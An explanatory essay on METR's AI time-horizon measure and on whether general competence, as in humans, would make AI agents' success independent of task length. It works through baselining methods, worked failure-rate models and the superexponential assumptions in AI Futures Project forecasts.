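# Human project length as an analogy for AI agents: does competence remove the limit on how long a task can be?

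## What a time horizon measures and where people come into it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run programs, read the results and continue from there. Some agents can now complete work that would take a programmer a day from a single set of instructions. It is less clear whether they could also do a month's or a year's work, and forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on the answer. By contrast, an employer who has watched a human engineer do good work for a week usually assumes that the engineer can complete a year-long project. Some forecasters expect the same to become true of AI, so that once an agent is generally capable, the length of a job will no longer limit what it can do.

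The usual measure of how long a job an AI agent can handle is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The 80% horizon is the length of task the AI completes 80% of the time.

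Most tests of AI measure how hard the questions are, but METR measures how long the tasks are. David Rein, one of the paper's co-authors, told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that models could already answer olympiad mathematics questions while still failing at simple errands. METR wanted to factor out expertise. Rein argued that if people who know the field do each task, the time they take may track something closer to agency, roughly the number of actions the task requires. Rein called this an open area and did not want to over-claim.

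### Timing the people

METR measures horizons on a fixed collection of test tasks, its task suite. The first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number to 228. The quickest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a short program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for simulating financial trades run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions.

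Each task has to be a single, coherent piece of work. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who knows about the earlier repairs can understand.

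To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt it and times them. They average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people attempt a typical task. For a small group of research-engineering tasks, people instead had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, so METR set the length of these tasks at eight hours and used the average human score as the pass mark.

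The length of an ordinary task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For two people, that means multiplying their times and taking the square root, so if one takes 2 hours and the other 8, the length is 4 hours, whereas an ordinary average would be 5. METR prefers the geometric mean because completion times tend to differ by multiples, and one very slow worker would dominate an ordinary average. The geometric mean also predicts AI success better. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, later estimated in a note for METR that ordinary averages would be about 25% longer.

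METR does not count failed attempts, partly because it would need many more attempts per task to work out how people's success depends on time. It also excludes them because many baseliners failed for reasons that Kwa and colleagues thought irrelevant to AI. Some lacked the expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly interruption or boredom. The pay scheme encouraged giving up, because a baseliner stuck on a hard task could earn more by starting another.

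METR bases a task's length only on the people who finished it. An "eight-hour task" took them about eight hours, and a person who gave up after six is not counted. METR's task lengths therefore cannot serve as evidence that people keep going on long work. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures probably makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so understates what AI can do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation.

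The human data are also thinnest at the long end. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. These estimates are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts 80% of them within a factor of four of the true length.

### From task lengths to a horizon

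Each agent then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the fall:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The fitted values of h and β are those that best match the agent's record of passes and fails. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success drops as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

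Take an agent with a horizon of 8 hours. For β, a reasonable value follows from a finding of Kwa and colleagues, that 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% horizons. That ratio requires β to be log 4 / log 5, or about 0.86. The agent's predicted success is then:

| Task length | Length relative to horizon | Predicted success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 1/8 | 86% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 50% |
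| 40 hours (a working week) | 5 | 20% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | about 21 | 7% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 250 | under 1% |

The last three rows are extrapolations, since no task in the 228-task suite is longer than 30 hours. The table includes them because the disagreement over human project length is largely about whether rows like these will stay true as agents improve.

In the formula, multiplying a task's length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty, so going from 1 hour to 10 is as hard for an agent as going from 10 to 100. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data and found that it holds only roughly. Tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

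### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures how much human labour an agent can replace at the stated success rate, not how long it can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one with an eight-hour horizon might finish in a morning a task that takes a person eight hours. If an agent spends a week on something a person could do in an afternoon, that is evidence only that it can do work that takes a person an afternoon.

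A 50% success rate at the horizon can include tasks that a model always completes and others that it always fails. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of the apparent limit on task length is therefore a limit on the kinds of task the model can do.

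Baseliners are also new to each project, like a freelance contractor or a new hire, and somebody who already knew the project would often be much quicker. The figure is for software work. When METR applied the same method to tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

### An older scale, and the growth of horizons

The idea of grading AI by human time is older than METR's measurements. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed a sliding scale to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). On Ngo's scale, a "t-AGI" outperforms the majority of experts at the majority of intellectual tasks when each expert has time t per task. A one-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI would handle exams and most tasks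 in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI would supervise large projects or write an operating system.

Ngo's standard is much stricter than METR's, which requires success half the time on a particular set of software tasks, so a month on one scale is not equivalent to a month on the other. Ngo's scale more or less ends at one year. A one-year AGI would beat people at "basically everything", because longer projects can almost always be split into pieces that can be done without understanding the whole. This is an argument that length stops mattering at some point, but it depends on how projects divide up and has little to do with the worker's competence.

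Horizons have grown fast. Growth is exponential when each doubling takes the same time, and superexponential when each doubling takes less time, or less added input, than the one before. A horizon that grows exponentially stays finite at any date, but if every doubling took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would pass every finite length within ten times the duration of the first doubling. In March 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours by METR's estimate, and in May METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

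METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, using the larger task suite, it measured a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, so growth seems to have sped up. This could be the start of superexponential growth or a one-time shift to faster exponential growth.

Forecasts depend heavily on which of these it is. Kwa points out that in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing only the setting for how sharply growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050. There is little data for choosing that setting, which is why an analogy with people has so much influence.

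### The human analogy, step by step

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, made an early version of the argument in a comment under Ngo's post. Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate, partly because AI would speed up AI research. The other reason, which doesn't depend on automated research, was that systems that had become really good at all tasks of about half an hour would need only a little more training to generalise to much longer ones. AI Futures Project's *Beyond the last horizon* explicitly makes the comparison with people. It says human intelligence "seems horizon-agnostic", since a poor coder can write neither short programs nor long ones and a good coder can write both.

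Laid out in full, the reasoning goes:

1. People who can manage work lasting days can usually manage work lasting months or years.
2. The cause is their general competence.
3. AI agents will acquire the same general competence.
4. So an agent's horizon will stop being limited, or nearly so, once the agent is competent enough.

The conclusion, the threshold claim, predicts in its strong form an unlimited horizon, meaning that success never falls below the stated rate however long the task. No curve of METR's form behaves like that while h is finite and β is above zero, so the claim implies that the curve will flatten out or stop applying. There is little sign of flattening yet. METR predicted unseen results better with a single slope shared by all agents than with a separate slope for each, which is weak evidence that the curve has so far kept a similar shape as agents have become stronger.

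Critics who say that people have limits too dispute step 1. They point to capable people who do well from day to day but still fail at long projects.

Step 2 may be wrong for a different reason. People on long projects also have memory, learn as they go, have reasons to continue, and have managers and colleagues who catch their mistakes. If these are why people can finish long projects, then skill at day-long tasks is at most part of the cause, and an agent could match that skill and still lose track of the work in the third month.

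Step 3 is open to the objection that the human pattern does not carry over to machines. In people, the ability to do a day's work and the ability to do a year's work go together, perhaps because both develop through the same life experience. Developers train AI differently, so it may gain the first ability without the second.

Some forecasters reach step 4 without the first two steps. They hold that human-level AI has an infinite horizon by definition, since an AI that can do whatever people can do must be able to do their longest projects. Kwa and colleagues themselves remark that a future AGI "could technically have an infinite time horizon". Evidence about human careers cannot settle that argument, because it depends on what "human-level" and "horizon" mean.

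## The case that competent people have no limit on project length

People don't normally measure ability by the longest task someone can finish. AI Futures Project points out that nobody expects a dull author to write only short books and a genius to write long ones, and that teenagers regularly publish fan fiction longer than any of Shakespeare's plays. It thinks coders are also good or bad at projects of every length.

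The fan fiction example is weak evidence because it shows that people without much talent can produce something long, while the claim holds only if their long work is about as good as their short work. Programming is a better test, because a program has to run. AI Futures Project relies on common experience for this example and offers no data, though many people who have worked with programmers would probably recognise the description.

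The authors make one exception, for people who work well for a few minutes and then lose concentration. They think AI agents fail at long tasks for a different reason, and recommend watching Claude, Anthropic's model, play a Pokémon game. In early 2025 it spent hours wandering through levels that a person would finish in minutes, lost track of its location and got stuck in loops. They also cite a comparison from METR's research. People's scores on a hard task usually keep improving as they spend longer on it, while an AI agent's scores level off if the task is beyond its horizon.

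The authors argue that, in this sense, people have no time horizon. METR's formula would give people a horizon of about an hour, but the authors attribute this to baseliners giving up on artificial tasks done for limited pay.

### Big projects as a series of small ones

AI Futures Project argues that people never tackle a twenty-year task as a single task. Mark Zuckerberg took about twenty years to turn Facebook from a dormitory project into a global company, but he worked on one stage at a time, first programming the website and later raising money and hiring. Each stage needed ordinary skills, such as coding or pitching to investors. To connect the stages, he also needed what AI Futures Project calls meta-skills, or skills for learning new skills, combining them and deciding which to use. Memory, organisation and planning also help connect the stages, and none of these abilities is specific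 to projects of a particular length.

Zuckerberg was chosen as an example because he succeeded, so his case shows how a long project can work but is little evidence of how often competent people complete one. Facebook's employees also did much of the later work.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at AI Futures Project, gives a more general account in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview with Filan. He calls the skills that matter long-horizon agency: breaking a problem down, telling whether the work is progressing, noticing and correcting mistakes, and switching approach when necessary. Someone building a payroll system splits it into parts, attempts one, checks whether it works, and moves on or changes the plan. A system ten times the size requires repeating the same loop more times, and perhaps splitting the parts into smaller ones.

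Lifland infers that lengthening a horizon should get easier as the horizon grows. Short tasks vary enormously, so going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many separate things. Going from 100-year to 500-year tasks is also a fivefold increase, but a worker who could complete a 100-year task would already have to be very good at planning and correcting errors, and would have little left to learn. Any improvement in those skills also helps at many points within a long task. AI Futures Project similarly expects going from one second to one day to require more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, though both multiply the length by roughly 100,000.

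Nobody can test a claim about 100-year tasks, and Lifland admits that the intuition is hard to formalize soundly. The reasoning also has a gap, because each extra pass through the loop is another chance to make a mistake that nobody catches. Besides general skills that apply at every length, a worker needs to catch and repair errors so dependably that additional months add very little risk.

### Why the authors think AI is different for now

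AI agents know more facts than any programmer, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they lack these general skills. AI Futures Project attributes the gap to training. In 2025 it guessed that a model's training was about 90% predicting the next word or word fragment in a text, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. Developers favour such tasks because they are easy to grade and need little time or computing power. A model in a data centre can practise them a billion times a day, but it cannot learn to run a company by founding a billion of them and waiting to see which survive.

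The underlying idea comes from a 2020 report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power advanced AI would need. Training adjusts a model in small steps, and each step requires some evidence about whether a change makes the model better or worse. Cotra's "effective horizon length" is the average amount of experience needed to get that evidence. A model predicting the next word gets it at once, but on a project lasting years the evidence may arrive only at the end, and luck will have affected the result. The model therefore needs far more experience to learn the same amount from such a project.

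By adulthood, most people have done tasks of many lengths, such as writing term papers, finishing video games, keeping up hobbies and maintaining friendships. A determined company could give an AI more papers and games than anyone could get through in a lifetime, but AI Futures Project thinks people would still have two advantages. Evolution has in effect trained our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years on long tasks such as seeking mates and avoiding predators. People can also learn from a few examples, while AI needs very many. There aren't a billion video games to train on, and playing that many at ten hours each would take ten billion hours.

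On this account, AI agents need more suitable practice, and developers can supply it. Kokotajlo held a simple version of this view while writing *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, as its lead author. Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo thought models were already very good at most things other than long-horizon agency. Kokotajlo also thought that developers had done little training aimed at long-horizon agency, and that increasing this training by a few factors of ten might be enough.

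Horizons have grown rapidly since then, roughly as this view would predict. But the explanation also weakens the human analogy, because it makes evolution another difference between how humans and machines are trained, and those differences might leave a machine good at day-long tasks but not at longer ones.

### From one month to two

A more modest version of the argument concerns the lengths that people actually work at. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) suggest in *Timelines Forecast*, released with *AI 2027*, that a two-month task is only slightly harder for people than a one-month task, while the difference in difficulty between a one-day and a two-day task is larger. They present this as an impression and cite no measurements.

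The claim that competent people have no limit on project length is plausible. Somebody who has completed a month's work has already had to plan, keep track of decisions and recover from mistakes, whereas a day's work may need little of that. Employers make a similar assumption when they hire people after a trial of a few days or weeks.

Lifland and Jurkovic doubt that the pattern will transfer to AI. They write that AI has so far solved tasks more through knowledge and less through general reasoning than people do. An agent might complete a day's work because its training included many similar jobs. If so, its success would be weak evidence that it could plan two months of unfamiliar work.

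Another forecaster went further in an online discussion, arguing that an AI with a reliable one-month horizon would basically not be limited by length in any way that people aren't. The forecaster was talking mainly about real work, but also thought the claim plausible for well-specified AI research tasks. The claim allows for whatever limits people themselves have, but it is still bold because it names a specific horizon, one month, at which any remaining difference between people and AI in this respect disappears. METR had chosen one month as a milestone for a related reason. AI Futures Project quotes its explanation that new employees take about that long to learn their way around and start producing value.

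### A worked model of the threshold

An agent can have an unlimited horizon and still fail often, provided that most of its failures come early.

Suppose first that an agent has a constant failure rate of 0.10 per hour, where a failure is a mistake that ruins the project. As in METR's measure, hours are the time a skilled person would need for the task. The agent's chance of completing a task of T hours is then e^(−0.10T). This chance is 50% at about 7 hours, which is the agent's horizon, and less than 2% for a 40-hour week. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon to about 14 hours, but the horizon stays finite unless the rate is zero.

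Now let the failure rate fall as the work goes on:

failure rate at hour t = h0/(1 + t/8)²

The rate starts at h0 and falls to a quarter of h0 after 8 hours and one thirty-sixth after 40 hours. An agent might follow this pattern if it made its riskiest decisions at the beginning and could repair nearly all its later mistakes once it had understood the project and set up good checks.

Adding up the failure rate over a task of T hours gives 8 × h0 × T/(T + 8), so the chance of success is:

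p = e^(−8 × h0 × T/(T + 8))

However long the task, T/(T + 8) never reaches 1, so success never falls below e^(−8 × h0). Different starting rates give these results:

| Starting failure rate (h0) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Level that success never falls below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 6 hours | 1.3 hours | 20% |
| 0.10 | 52 hours | 3.1 hours | 45% |
| 0.09 | 207 hours | 3.6 hours | 49% |
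| 0.087 | about 1,900 hours | 3.8 hours | just under 50% |
| 0.05 | unlimited | 10 hours | 67% |
| 0.025 | unlimited | unlimited | 82% |

The 50% horizon becomes unlimited once the starting rate, h0, falls to about 0.0866. Just above that threshold, small reductions in h0 lengthen the horizon greatly. Cutting h0 by 13%, from 0.10 to 0.087, takes the horizon from a little over a working week to nearly a working year. A plot of the 50% horizon would therefore rise steeply even though the agents had improved only slightly.

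At h0 = 0.05 the agent completes at least 67% of tasks of any length, so task length would not matter to a customer who could accept one failure in three. But its 80% horizon is only about 10 hours, so a customer who needed four successes in five would still have to limit it to tasks little longer than a day's work.

By the same arithmetic, the claim about a reliable one-month horizon depends on how the failure rate changes during a task. An agent that completes 80% of month-long tasks will complete at least 79% of tasks of any length if its failure rate falls as in the formula, so the claim is almost exactly right in that case. If its failure rate is constant, it will complete only about 7% of year-long tasks.

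The model illustrates the threshold claim but is not evidence for it, because the formula assumes the rapid fall in risk that produces the threshold. If the bracket were not squared, risk would fall more slowly and there would be no threshold. The 50% horizon would be 37 hours at h0 = 0.05, 248 hours at 0.025 and about 8,200 hours at 0.0125. Each halving of h0 would multiply the horizon by more than the last, but the horizon would always be finite. METR's curve is closer to this version. If we treat that curve as a record of a single long project, the failure rate late in the project falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time already spent, which is too slow to produce a threshold.

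Lifland expects real agents' success rates to begin levelling off on longer tasks as their long-horizon agency improves, but he told Filan that this did not seem to have started.

AI agents show a similar pattern in one reported case, software tasks whose results they can easily check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) estimated that in March 2026 the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years, as long as they needed few new ideas. The 90% horizon was much shorter. An agent can write tests for its own work and keep going until the program passes them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. Redwood Research argues that an agent can have an infinite horizon if it is general enough and good enough at recovering from errors, and that it can be less general where mistakes are easy to spot.

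This is the best support for the mechanism so far, but the estimate is a judgement based on a few projects. The gap between the 50% and 90% horizons could also arise without any fall in risk if agents always succeed at some kinds of large task and always fail at others.

### How much forecasts depend on it

In April 2025 Lifland gave superexponential and exponential growth a weight of 45% each, and slower than exponential growth 10%. Jurkovic's weights were 40%, 50% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. A month later Lifland revised the model so that the chance of superexponential growth started lower and rose as horizons lengthened, because the arguments for it seemed stronger at longer horizons.

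By the 2026 interview, the probability Lifland gave to superexponential growth had risen to about 90%. That figure includes very mild versions, such as one in which each doubling needs 99% as much added input as the last. In practice, that version would be hard to distinguish from exponential growth.

The change does not seem to have come mainly from new measurements. Lifland described the original 45% as a compromise between believing that growth should be superexponential and lacking empirical support for it. Lifland based that belief on the skills argument and on the idea that an AI better than people at everything would have an infinite horizon, and said it was not very sensitive to past data.

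In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo leaned against reading the recent speed-up in METR's trend as the start of superexponential growth. Other AI benchmarks had sped up too, including some that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. A more likely cause was that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they could not keep expanding it at that pace.

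The assumption matters so much partly because nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace programmers. Lifland's 80% range for the horizon required on METR-style tasks ran from one month to 1,200 years, with a middle estimate of 10 years. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. With those numbers, and ignoring any help from AI in doing AI research, the waiting times are:

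| 80% horizon required | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 working month | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 working years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 working years | 104 months | 41 months |
| Unlimited | never | 45 months |

Uncertainty about the required project length spreads the forecast date over more than five years if the doubling time stays constant, but over little more than one year if doublings keep getting shorter. A forecaster who accepts superexponential growth therefore hardly needs to know how long a programmer's hardest projects are.

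Forecasts from the full models, which include factors such as AI speeding up research, also change when the assumption is dropped. With Lifland's middle settings, the *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 under superexponential growth and in September 2028 under exponential growth. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

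The group's December 2025 model predicts when AI will reach a slightly lower milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI reaches it when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Switching to exponential growth moved Kokotajlo's date from 2029 to 2034. With horizons doubling about every four months, as they seemed to have done recently, the exponential date was 2030, so the assumption matters less when current growth is faster. Kokotajlo was also unsure about holding the other settings fixed, because the horizon an Automated Coder needs may mean something different if growth is exponential.

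These settings depend heavily on personal judgement. To choose how sharply growth accelerates, Lifland wrote down how hard various jumps in horizon seemed, before seeing what his answers would imply, then looked for a simple function that roughly matched them. He also gave some weight to fitting past data. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well but predict that horizons become infinite in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland replied that this problem was unavoidable until forecasters had a trend they could agree on.

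Estimates of the required horizon can also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. Together with evidence of faster doubling, this helped move his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

A forecaster could reject the threshold claim and still expect almost complete automation of AI research and development within a few years. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa left out time horizons because the AI Futures model was too sensitive to them. Kwa assumed that the share of AI research and development that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as computing power grows and algorithms become more efficient, without ever reaching 100%. The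 median date for 99% automation was 2032. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and described its inputs as educated guesses. Automating 99% of AI research and development is also a different milestone from automating all coding.

AI Futures Project itself now relies less on time horizons. In a later 2026 update, its forecasters gave most weight to coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies, partly because people disagree so strongly about whether horizons grow superexponentially. They still expect uplift to accelerate somewhat, but this acceleration affects the forecast date much less. Forecasts based on uplift, company revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, but acknowledged that their existing beliefs might have unconsciously biased their choice of inputs.

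## Whether human-level AI must have an infinite horizon by definition

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues argue that human-level AI has an infinite horizon by definition: if an AGI can complete every task that expert humans can, with a success rate of at least X%, its X% horizon "will necessarily be infinite". They add that such an AI would only have to complete tasks that take people arbitrarily long, not be arbitrarily capable. The argument doesn't depend on how people handle long projects.

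Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Experts can complete tasks of any length.
2. An AGI can complete every task that experts can, and succeeds at least X% of the time.
3. Its success rate therefore never drops below X%, however long the task, so its X% horizon is infinite.
4. A horizon that grows exponentially is still finite on any given date.
5. So if an AGI ever arrives, horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

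Steps 3 and 4 are sound. Kwa and colleagues leave step 1 unstated, and it isn't literally true, because people retire and die. A reader of AI Futures Project's blog estimated that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does about ten years of it, which limits any one person's software task to ten years. By that estimate, an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would be superhuman, and one that completed 200-year tasks would obviously be, though both horizons are finite.

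Step 2 requires more than matching people, because experts fail too. When Kwa and colleagues applied their formula to the baseliners, they got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. They had expected about eight hours, the most time METR would pay for on one task, and they attribute the shortfall to how the baseliners were paid. Still, an AI that succeeded as often as these baseliners at every task length would be at human level in an ordinary sense, with a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. The argument's infinite horizon follows only from its definition of AGI as something whose success rate stays above X% at every length.

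### Acceleration, or no AGI

Step 5 is conditional, so someone who accepts it can conclude either that growth will accelerate or that the present trend will never lead to AGI. Critics in online discussions have objected that the argument begs the question, because using it to show that growth will accelerate requires assuming that AGI is coming.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to AGI arriving within ten years and a 50% chance to superexponential growth, and treats the two as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 25%. The argument rules out the one in which AGI arrives while growth stays exponential, so the other three now have a probability of one third each. The forecaster's probability of superexponential growth rises from 50% to 67%, but the probability of AGI within ten years falls from 50% to 33%. The forecaster had thought that a long but finite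 horizon would be enough for AGI, and now believes that AI has further to go.

Defenders can reply that they have other grounds for expecting AGI. Lifland told Filan on AXRP that he believes an AI will eventually be a heavy favourite to finish essentially any task faster than the best person in the world. An argument that starts from that belief and infers the shape of the curve isn't circular. But its conclusion can't then count as evidence for the belief, and it gives nobody a reason to expect AGI sooner. A forecaster who expects acceleration because long tasks need few extra skills does have such a reason, but that is a separate argument.

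### A fixed pass mark

Lifland and Jurkovic mention the argument in a note to their 2025 forecast and then partly retract it. METR grades an AI on how often it succeeds, without comparing its success rate to people's. Lifland and Jurkovic concede that the horizon will stay finite as long as success keeps declining with length, and point out that METR has seen such a decline in its human baseliners. Horizons might still become extremely large, which they think would lend some support to superexponential growth. They say it is unclear how much this bears on the range of lengths they were forecasting.

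The concession is slightly too strong, because a success rate that declines towards a floor above 50%, as in the worked model of the threshold, still gives an infinite 50% horizon. But on METR's fitted curve, any decline eventually takes the success rate to zero, so an AI could outperform every expert at every task length and still have a finite horizon by METR's measure. One defender of the argument accepted in an online exchange that horizons measured this way could grow smoothly for a billion years without ever becoming infinite.

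### What counts as a ten-year task

METR's way of assigning lengths also works badly for very long tasks, because it times only successful attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after many skilled mathematicians had failed. By METR's rule, this is a seven-year task. If an AI failed to prove an equally hard theorem, it would be odd to say that it couldn't do what people can do in seven years, since almost nobody could prove such a theorem in that time.

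Suppose a mathematician has a 1% chance of solving a problem in each year of work. If many mathematicians try for ten years each, fewer than one in ten will solve it, and those who do will take about five years on average. If we measure task length using only the successful attempts, this is a five-year task, but a mathematician who could keep working indefinitely would need 100 years on average. An AI that solved half of such problems would have a 50% horizon of about five years, even though it succeeded about five times as often as the mathematicians. An AI well beyond human experts might therefore have a finite horizon of only a few years when measured this way.

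Filan put a similar case to Lifland, in which only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task in an hour and an AI succeeds at such tasks 30% of the time. The AI is far better than people at these tasks, yet METR's method gives it a 50% horizon of less than an hour. Lifland agreed that this was unintuitive, but noted that in practice huge numbers of people had not failed METR's tasks.

Lifland prefers another definition. It measures how long the task takes a person who is typical for it, or an expert, and assumes that this person would always finish eventually, because with unlimited time they could try every possible strategy. The AI succeeds only if it completes the task at least as efficiently as the person would.

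On this definition the mathematicians' problem is a 100-year task, and Filan's case no longer looks strange. Step 1 also becomes true, because the imagined person never retires. An AI now succeeds at a task if it finishes in less time than the person would take. If it were very likely to do that on nearly every task of every length, its horizon would be infinite.

The argument works best in this version, but it still has problems. Nobody can time a person who works for 500 years. The definition also assumes the person's endless stamina, so it can't be evidence that real people have no limits. And an AI that was only as good as the person would beat them about half the time. Lifland and Jurkovic expected an AI with the same skill as METR's baseliners to score somewhat below 50%, partly because counting only the baseliners' successful attempts shortens the times the AI has to beat. An AI at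 exactly human level therefore need not have an infinite 50% horizon, though it would have one if it were slightly better than people and kept that advantage at every task length.

### Errors that nobody can undo

A different objection is that no real system could have an infinite horizon. Language models choose their output partly at random, so developers probably can't eliminate the risk of a mistake that the AI can't recover from. Any such constant risk, however small, keeps the horizon finite.

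The objection depends on distinguishing two reasons an AI might fail at a long task. The task may be so difficult that the AI never considers the right approach, or it may have so many steps that the AI slips up somewhere. A video game with 200 levels may need no cleverer ideas than a game with two, but it gives a programmer many more chances to introduce a fatal bug. More intelligence would solve the first problem but might only reduce the second. METR's longer tasks tend to be harder and to have more steps, so its success rates don't show which problem is holding agents back. The pass mark also matters, because a few bugs are harmless if only 80% of the levels have to work, but one is enough to fail if they all do.

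The objection assumes that the risk per step never falls below some fixed level. If the risk shrank quickly enough, the chance of overall success would level off above zero. A real agent probably could not keep reducing its risk forever, but this makes little difference to forecasting, because an agent that made an average of one unrecoverable error per million hours of work would already have a 50% horizon of about 693,000 hours, or nearly 350 working years.

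The objection is stronger against the claim that human-level AI must have an infinite horizon by definition. People also make fatal mistakes and have finite memories, so an AI could match them completely without having an infinite horizon.

The physicist who set the ten-year ceiling argued more generally that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon will always be finite. Chess engines are far better than any grandmaster, yet they can't solve infinitely long puzzles. The physicist expected horizons to keep growing exponentially through ten, 100 and 1,000 years, well past anything a person could do.

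### Measuring AI against people

Kokotajlo replied to the reader with a toy model that defines an AI's horizon by comparing the AI with a person. One line shows how much the person achieves as they spend longer on a task, and another shows the same for the AI. The AI starts ahead, but the person's line rises faster and overtakes it. The AI's horizon is the point where the lines cross.

If the AI starts 8 points ahead and the person gains 1 point per hour, the lines cross at these times:

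| AI's gain per hour | Person overtakes after |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 points | 16 hours |
| 0.9 points | 80 hours |
| 0.99 points | 800 hours |
| 1 point | never |

The AI's horizon becomes infinite as soon as it improves as fast as the person, without either needing unlimited ability. The reader objected that real performance levels off over time, for both people and machines. Kokotajlo agreed that straight lines were an oversimplification but said curves led to the same qualitative conclusions. The reader suggested instead keeping growth exponential and lowering the horizon an AI needs to automate coding, which Kokotajlo also accepted as reasonable.

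One analyst has applied a relative definition to METR's data. The analyst compared METR's success curve for the baseliners with its curve for each AI, and took the AI's horizon to be the length at which the two curves cross. Below that length the AI is more reliable than people, and above it people are more reliable. In the notation of METR's formula, the crossing point t is given by:

log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂)/(β₁ − β₂)

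Here h₁ and β₁ are the AI's 50% horizon and slope, and h₂ and β₂ are the baseliners'. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, against 98 minutes for the baseliners, but its success fell more steeply with task length, with a slope of about 0.84 against about 0.56. The curves cross at about 270 minutes, so GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. As an AI's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point moves towards infinity.

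Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had almost the same slope as the baseliners. Its relative horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or about 3.7 million working years. The analyst then asked what would happen if better-motivated people could complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, where METR's curve for the baseliners gives 22%. The results for Claude and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released shortly before it, were:

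| Model | Compared with METR's baseliners | Compared with the more successful people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 440 minutes | 39.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 444 billion minutes | 35.9 minutes |

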